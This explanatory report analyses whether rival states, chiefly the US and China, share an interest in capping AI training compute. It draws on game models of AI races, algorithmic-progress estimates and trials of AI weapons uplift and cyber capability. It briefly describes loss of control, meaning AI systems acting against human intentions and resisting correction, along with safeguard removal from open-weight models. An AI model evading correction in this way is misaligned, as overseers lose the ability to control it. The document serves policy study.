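# Which dangerous AI capability gives rival states a shared interest in capping AI training

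## What a training cap is and which dangers it could target

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers have proposed such a cap as the core of an international agreement on AI, with the United States and China as its most important members. No such cap exists between states today.

Every state would have to give something up to accept a training cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty and acknowledges these losses. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would cede its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial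 markets would take losses. China would have to admit a rival's inspectors to its data centres and give up the hope of pulling ahead. A government will accept such losses only to avoid something worse, and rivals will accept them together only if each expects to be better off. Which danger could give the United States and China reason to accept a cap at the same time?

### What a cap counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute. This total doesn't depend on speed, so a hundred chips working for one day perform as many operations as one chip working for a hundred days.

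The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues use as their standard. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which the draft treaty bans training, takes two years, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes two centuries. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so twice as long in each case is more realistic.

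According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer needs about 23,000 H100s running at half of peak speed to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a hundred days.

Inspectors can find 23,000 chips because AI chips are expensive and specialised, a handful of factories make them, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Finished models are much harder to police. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster, and that no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A cap therefore has to take effect before the dangerous model exists.

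Governments care about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would rather limit that directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy". An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), makes the weaker claim that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk".

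Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, show that training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Epoch combines many tests into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 126. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, used a fifth as much compute and scores 145. Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, scores only two points more than Kimi and may have used a hundred times as much compute, though Epoch labels its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative. More compute does produce more capability within one generation of methods, but the relation is loose across generations and companies.

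### Why a cap leaks

The gap between GPT-4 and Kimi illustrates the main weakness of any fixed limit. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. Scher and colleagues assume it falls by a factor of three each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. The size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch then shrinks at the same rate, and if the trend continues, they will eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers.

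Newer estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and Ho warns that the evidence is "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures only how much less compute later models need to match a level that some model has already reached. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds much slower progress. The rate matters a great deal to a treaty.

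| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | about 10 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | about 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | a little over 1 year |

These numbers measure different things. The low one leaves out better data, which a cap would not stop. The high one describes imitation, which is what matters if the worry is that a small group will reproduce a capability a large laboratory already has.

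A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help more in larger training runs. Developers who stopped scaling up would stop getting those gains. The argument is attractive but relies on experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the results extrapolated to 10²³. Ho also notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. In an early case, the small model kept 97% of the large one's performance with 3% of the compute. A treaty that leaves today's large models in service would let developers keep using them for distillation.

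If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, what Ho calls effective compute grows fifteenfold. A cap removes the growth in compute, which is about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or about 40% if efficiency grows tenfold. A cap alone therefore slows AI but does not stop it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes this point about the MIRI design, and it is why the MIRI draft also restricts some AI research.

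### Five dangers a cap could target

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone to make or use a biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapon. The fear is that non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, criminal organisations or individuals, will gain this ability. An engineered disease could spread across borders and kill people in any country. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if non-state actors can build a pathogen, though either might value the same knowledge in its own laboratories. Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download their files, run them privately and remove their safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open-weight model from a Beijing company answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in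 the comparison.

Offensive cyber capability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems, benefits a different group, which includes criminals but also intelligence services and armed forces, which already do this work. Any country with networked banks, hospitals and power stations can be a victim, including the attackers' own. Much of the capability already exists. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most capable models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in one. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate how well the models would do against a defended one. Even so, a cap on new training would leave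 these models' existing capabilities in place.

Automated AI research means AI systems developing better AI systems with little or no human labour. The first state to achieve it could gain a large lead, and its rivals would be the first to suffer. If the resulting systems proved dangerous, the harm would spread to everyone. Barnett expects the temptation to be especially strong here because the danger is less obvious than that of a system that can do harm directly. Automated researchers could also undermine the cap by using existing chips to discover methods that let a small training run match a large one. If the best methods improve results only in large runs, a cap would hold back automated researchers too. Ho finds this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

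Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It harms everyone, including the state that trained the system, and benefits no government. But a developer who thinks the risk is small can expect profit and power if nothing goes wrong, so rivals who agree on how bad the outcome would be may still disagree about whether to run the risk. Experts also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI eventually outperforms people at every task.

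Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It is a level of ability, whereas loss of control is a failure that could occur at that level or below it. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist, and every other state would lose. If the superintelligence did not obey, no one would win. A government's view of superintelligence therefore depends on whether it believes such a system can be controlled and whether it expects to build the first one.

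In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also count war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian order among the core risks. Both depend on what governments do once they have a capability or see a rival about to get it, so they are better understood as reasons to fear the five than as separate targets for a cap.

### A shared fear is not yet a shared interest in a cap

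Two governments can fear the same event and still have no reason to sign an agreement. They share a fear if the event would leave both worse off. They share an interest in a remedy if some joint measure would leave both better off than doing nothing. They share an interest in a cap only if each would rather both stop at the limit than neither, even after accounting for the AI it would give up, and neither can find a less burdensome measure that works as well.

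Almost every government fears weapons uplift, but there are ways to address it without limiting the size of anyone's training runs. Developers can strengthen safeguards or keep a model's files private, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Limiting training is better suited to automated AI research, because safeguards against misuse are little help when the model's owner wants it to do the research. It is less clear whether both sides would give up that capability.

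States can agree on the same limit in FLOP for different reasons, and Scher and colleagues expressly hope for support from people who don't worry about AI escaping control. Such support could get a treaty signed, but disagreement about its purpose would make it harder to maintain. Finke argues that to judge when the limit can safely rise, signatories must agree on why they imposed it as well as on what it forbids. A state that joined to stop terrorists might consider the cap unnecessary once laboratories guard their models well, while one that joined for fear of extinction would want to keep it. The purpose also affects who can be exempt. A treaty against terrorism can exempt the signatories' armed forces, but a treaty against uncontrollable AI cannot sensibly do so, because a military laboratory can lose control of a system as easily as a company can.

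### How far ahead the United States is

How much each side would lose from a cap depends on how far apart their AI capabilities are. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Government tests in 2026 gave similar results. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December.

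Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which came out in July, beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. The headline overstated China's progress. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3% in October, the smallest on record, but that percentage can't be converted into months. By contrast, the latest figure, from the end of November, is a possible lag of up to nine months. It comes from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

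A fair estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026 is six to nine months, though it varies widely between skills and covers only models that outsiders can test. A lead of that size is valuable but easy to lose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, they expect somebody else to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

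### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

No government has faced this decision, so the evidence is indirect. Game models can show when two rivals gain by stopping together, but the modeller has to assume the payoffs. Trials measure how much AI helps a novice or an attacker under controlled conditions, and incidents show what has gone wrong in practice. The history of arms control shows which technologies rivals gave up, and bargaining experiments test whether people converge on a limit because it stands out. Official statements and talks show what governments are willing to endorse, though these positions may understate their private fears or include commitments they wouldn't honour. The exemptions are the most informative part of draft treaties because they show who the drafters decided would keep the dangerous capability.

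## Game models of when rivals gain from stopping together

A simple model shows how much the value of a cap depends on the danger it targets. Two equally matched states each choose whether to keep to a training cap or to race for a dangerous capability. The numbers are hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A two-state illustration

The choice depends on five quantities:

- H is the harm to each state if the capability leads to disaster.
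- p is the probability of that disaster once somebody builds the capability.
- r is the share of the harm that cheaper measures remove, such as guarding models or screening DNA orders.
- b is the ordinary benefit of AI progress that a state gives up under a cap.
- A is the advantage to a state that has the capability alone. Its rival loses the same amount.

The remaining danger, p(1−r)H, is the expected harm that measures short of a cap leave in place. If both states keep to the cap, each gets the baseline of 0. If both race, each gets b minus the remaining danger, because equal rivals are as likely to lose the advantage as to win it. A state that races alone gets A + b minus the remaining danger. A state that keeps to the cap alone gets −A minus the remaining danger, since it falls behind and a disaster abroad hurts it as much as one at home.

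A joint cap therefore beats a race when p(1−r)H exceeds b. When p(1−r)H is between b and A + b, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do better under a cap but each gains by cheating. When it exceeds A + b, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to keep to the cap as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Other writers call this a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game.

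With H = 100 and b = 5, four cases come out as follows.

| Capability | Assumed values | Remaining danger | Both cap | Both race | Race alone | Cap alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist weapons uplift | p = 0.1, r = 0.9, A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 | No reason to cap |
| Automated AI research | p = 0.3, r = 0, A = 40 | 30 | 0 | −25 | 15 | −70 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Superintelligence believed uncontrollable | p = 0.8, r = 0, A = 40 | 80 | 0 | −75 | −35 | −120 | Assurance game |
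| Superintelligence believed controllable | p = 0.1, r = 0, A = 80 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 75 | −90 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A cap against terrorism is not worth having here because it imposes a loss of 5 and averts an expected harm of only 1. Without the less burdensome measures, the expected harm would be 10 and a cap would be worth having. Neither state would then be tempted to cheat, because a terrorist's new weapon gives neither of them an advantage. The break-even point is r = 0.5, so a cap stops being worth having once the less burdensome measures remove more than half of the harm.

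With automated AI research, by contrast, both states want the cap, but a state that cheats while its rival complies gets 15 instead of 0, and the rival gets −70. Both therefore race, and each gets −25.

A state that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable does not want to build it alone, because its payoff would be −35. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because racing gives it −75 and keeping to the cap gives it −120. Two states that both dread the danger can therefore still end up racing if they distrust each other enough. A state should keep to the cap only if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than (A + b) divided by the remaining danger. Here that threshold is 45/80, or 56%.

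How much cheating inspectors must catch also depends on the capability. The two percentages here assume that a state caught cheating gains no head start, because its rival rejoins the race on equal terms. To deter cheating on automated research, inspectors must catch at least 38% of attempts in time. For controllable superintelligence they must catch at least 94%, because the prize is larger and the danger smaller. For uncontrollable superintelligence, neither state wants to cheat if its rival complies, so inspectors need only convince each side that the other is complying.

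### When one side is ahead

The United States and China are not equally matched. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race to automate AI research, and gains 40 by winning or loses 40 by losing, its average gain is 24. Adding b and subtracting the remaining danger gives the leader a race payoff of −1 and the laggard −49. Both still prefer the cap, but the leader is almost indifferent, and a small additional loss, such as secrets exposed by an inspection, would make it prefer to race. If its chance of winning is above about 81%, it prefers to race even without that loss.

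The laggard gains 49 from the cap, so it could offer concessions to win the leader's consent. But it would have to trust the leader to honour the bargain, and the leader is still tempted to cheat.

A lead weakens a state's interest in a cap far more when superintelligence would be controllable than when it would not. With an advantage of 80 at stake, the leader prefers racing once its chance of winning exceeds 53%. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, even a leader certain to win the race gets −35, so it still has an interest in a cap however large its lead.

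*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares forms of governance and describes the same asymmetry without a formal race model. It argues that states that don't know whether they will win a race prefer rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As a state or company grows more confident of winning, it wants less governance, or rules that keep others from joining the leading group. If this is right, a cap is easiest to negotiate while the outcome is uncertain, and a leader that accepts limits may prefer limits on everyone else.

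### What published race models allow states to do

Published models differ in their conclusions partly because their players have different choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The teams cannot stop racing, and each chooses only how careful to be.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

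Each team cuts safety until a further cut would add more risk than it is worth in better odds of winning. The teams then reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) for n teams, or zero once μ reaches en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

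| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, which matters for an agreement between only two states. The race is safest when no one knows how far along any team is, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to take risks. Inspections that revealed how near each side was to a breakthrough could therefore make the race more dangerous if the treaty later collapsed. They acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

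*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them is certain to build AGI, and it receives a larger prize than the other. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

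Whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much accelerating improves a country's odds of winning. Say the first prize is worth 100 and the second 20, and a country that accelerates against a steady rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Accelerating is then worth 20% of the 80-point difference, or 16. If c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 16, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A huge prize therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma only if accelerating also makes a real difference to who wins it.

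Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating would bring a net gain of 6 in a single round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, restraint holds as long as steady development yields at least 0.67 more than acceleration in each round before AGI arrives. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which countries can benefit from careful development or punish a rival for cheating.

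In this model, restraint means developing AGI carefully, and somebody builds it in any case, so the result supports shared safety rules more directly than a halt. The model also uses a single cost c to cover weapons misuse, uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. That is reasonable for a general study of racing, but it obscures which capability a training cap should target, since weapons misuse may have easier remedies that uncontrolled AI lacks.

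*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds could help restraint, whereas Root finds that they sharpen competition, so an ongoing relationship between rivals does not guarantee cooperation. In both studies, restraint makes sense only when the shared danger is large.

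### How large the danger must be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for the prisoner's dilemma to become an assurance game. In its model, states can choose not to build superintelligence. A state that builds it gets the winner's payoff if the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, and suffers doom if it isn't. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game changes once the probability of doom passes 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

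These thresholds are lower than those in the two-state illustration for two reasons. In the illustration, the disaster is only two and a half times as large as the advantage from automated research, and a state gets its advantage even when control fails. If a state gets the advantage only when control holds, the probability needed to remove the temptation to cheat falls from 45% to 32% when A is 40, and from 85% to 47% when A is 80. The revised figures are more plausible for superintelligence, since a state that has lost control of its AI has little use for a lead. Automated research at p = 0.3 is still a prisoner's dilemma, but only just, because the revised threshold is 32%.

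*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence creates an assurance game even if its makers can probably control it. The paper assumes, as the case for racing does, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat a nuclear power's deterrent would give that power reason to attack before its rival finished building it. An advantage of that size also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of the system would gain the same overwhelming power over their own country.

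In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0 (reading the column player's payoff first where the choices differ). With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, far below the 56% in the illustration. But Katzke and Futerman assign these payoffs without deriving them, and by setting 10 for mutual cooperation against 2 for racing alone, they already assume their conclusion that racing alone is worth little.

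In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States has no agreement with China and is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement could reverse that decision by bringing the perceived chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification, which makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs. A state that expects its rival to respond in kind then has no reason to cheat.

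Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that control isn't enough, but their argument depends heavily on the risk of war. In the illustration, the chance of disaster from a controllable superintelligence would have to rise from 10% to at least 47% before the temptation to cheat disappeared. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that visible, runaway progress in a rival's AI would make an attack more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that threats of sabotage could not keep the peace because they are not credible. Fear of attack therefore gives a leader some reason for restraint, but probably not enough to outweigh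 the prospect of permanent military dominance.

The kind of game also determines who can enforce an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that professional bodies and shared norms can provide much of the enforcement when the problem is coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, states or international bodies must back the rules with rewards and penalties. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a prisoner's dilemma, because advances in commercial AI spread quickly to the military and states will want the power that comes with faster growth.

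### When the two sides judge the risk differently

In most of these models, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Real governments do not, and the two superintelligence cases in the illustration show how much this matters, because they could describe the same system as assessed by two governments.

Suppose one government believes that superintelligence has an 80% chance of causing disaster and the other puts it at 30%, with A at 40 for both. The more confident government expects to gain 15 by cheating, so it races whatever its rival does. The more fearful one anticipates this and races too, although it expects a payoff of −75. Both would still prefer an enforceable cap. If the confident government's estimate fell below 5%, it would not want a cap. One government's fear is therefore not enough to sustain an agreement. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's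 curse", in which several actors can each take a risky step and the least cautious one decides for everyone.

Governments can also disagree about who is winning. If each side in the automated research case believes it has an 85% chance of coming first, each expects a payoff of 3 from racing, so neither wants a cap. They cannot both be right, and if they are evenly matched, the expected payoff for each is −25. Rendall and colleagues think such mistakes are likely because AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, tests of its abilities are imprecise, and hidden cyberattacks may have weakened a country without its knowledge.

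A state that plans to race also benefits if its rival stops, so it has every reason to express alarm and promise restraint. Such statements are therefore weak evidence of what a state will do. They are more credible when the state also accepts a burden, such as admitting inspectors. Finke thinks governments are more willing to accept such burdens when they strongly believe in a danger. He points to the inspections that states accepted under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

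Beliefs about the rival's intentions can also start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. But they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. That response would be rational in an assurance game, where a state should race once it loses enough confidence in the other's restraint.

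A state may also fear defeat more than it values victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that fear of losing does not by itself create a temptation to cheat, because a state whose rival is keeping to the cap is not losing. But the fear does mean that a state needs more trust in its rival before it will accept a cap. If defeat brings a loss of 100 in the illustration while victory still brings a gain of 40, the confidence needed to cap uncontrollable superintelligence rises from 56% to 68%.

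### Governments are not single players

The models treat each country as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs, but the people in a country who gain from a race are often not the ones who would suffer most from a disaster. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, while most of the harm falls on other people, so it may want to race even when the country as a whole would be better off with a cap.

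Companies can also influence what their governments believe. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. In the model, such lobbying raises a government's estimate of A and lowers its confidence that the rival will show restraint, even though the technology has not changed.

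Political leaders have private interests too. Katzke and Futerman warn that a superintelligence would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it. An ambitious leader might see that as a benefit, even though the country would see it as a harm. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that someone might also want to build superintelligence quickly in the hope of escaping death from old age. The author doubts that government leaders think this way but allows that company heads might.

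The division between states and companies also makes a cap easier to impose. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that companies are running the AI projects that resemble the wartime Manhattan Project, and that a government can bind companies by law more easily than a treaty can bind governments. Two governments that wanted a cap could each impose it at home. This advantage may not last, because states that notice how far they have fallen behind their own companies may try to take over the work.

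### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

In the models so far, each state cares only about its own payoff. Katzke and Futerman make this assumption explicitly, with states that want security and don't seek dominance. A government that sees world politics as a contest for position may care about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's.

A government that cares only about how it fares relative to its rival gives no weight to a shared disaster. If both sides lose 100, the difference between them is still zero. Such a government sees mutual restraint and a mutual race as equally good, and racing alone as always better. No danger that hurts both sides equally, however large, could persuade it to accept a cap.

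Few governments are likely to be that extreme, but a milder form of the same attitude can matter. With the payoffs in the table, a state that counts 30% of its rival's loss as its own gain would be tempted to build even an uncontrollable superintelligence. That result again assumes that the state gains an advantage even after it loses control of the system. If it gains the advantage only when it keeps control, it must count more than 76% of its rival's loss as a gain to be tempted. Relative gains are thus a weak reason to risk extinction, since neither state would survive to benefit from them.

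Counting a rival's loss as a gain gives a state a much stronger reason to cheat on automated research, where one state can come out well ahead. A state that counts half of its rival's loss this way values successful cheating at 50 instead of 15. To deter it, inspectors would have to catch 80% of attempts in time, compared with 38% for a state that cares only about itself.

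## Whether terrorist use of AI justifies a training cap

In the two-state illustration, a cap against terrorism wasn't worth having, but only because of the assumption that less burdensome measures remove 90% of the harm. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how much AI helps a would-be attacker and how well those measures work.

### What controlled trials have found

Researchers usually measure weapons uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing the groups' results. The most recent trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), had no internet-only group. The company recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten of them its new open-weight model, Beam, and the other ten Kimi K3. Each person had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans.

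The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The study can't support that conclusion because it compared the two models only with each other, with no group using just the internet.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also tests how much its models help experts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

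Its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November and also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

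Those figures are graders' estimates, made without a control group for comparison. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran controlled trials of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists. Participants with the model earned 64% of the available points, while those with only the internet earned 37%. Even the participants' best plans were not fully viable.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, run at Amazon, in which 527 non-experts planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only the internet, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically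 significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. When participants revised their chemical plans, the operational side improved but the science did not, and biological plans showed the least uplift. On the most sceptical of the experts' average estimates, an AI-assisted biological plan had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 21% for a radiological one. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests.

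Someone with a good plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of that step, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off.

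Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

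Test scores had suggested a greater danger. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The gap may exist because laboratory skill comes from practice, which a chatbot can't supply, or because the chatbots gave bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 AI users had reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan, but only 29 had. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than 21%, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial today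 could well find more uplift.

AI already helps novices a lot with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

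Early trials found much less benefit from AI. In a 2024 RAND study that Gupta and colleagues summarise, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some of them using AI models from the summer of 2023. The plans made with AI did not differ significantly in viability from those made without it (p = 0.64). An OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than three years old.

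### What the trials cannot show

All these trials report averages, but a terrorist attack needs only one success. The Kimi user who scored 56 points may have been lucky, unusually able or unusually good at questioning the model, and a sample of ten is too small to tell which. Even a trial with 153 people would probably miss an effect that turned one novice in a thousand into a capable attacker.

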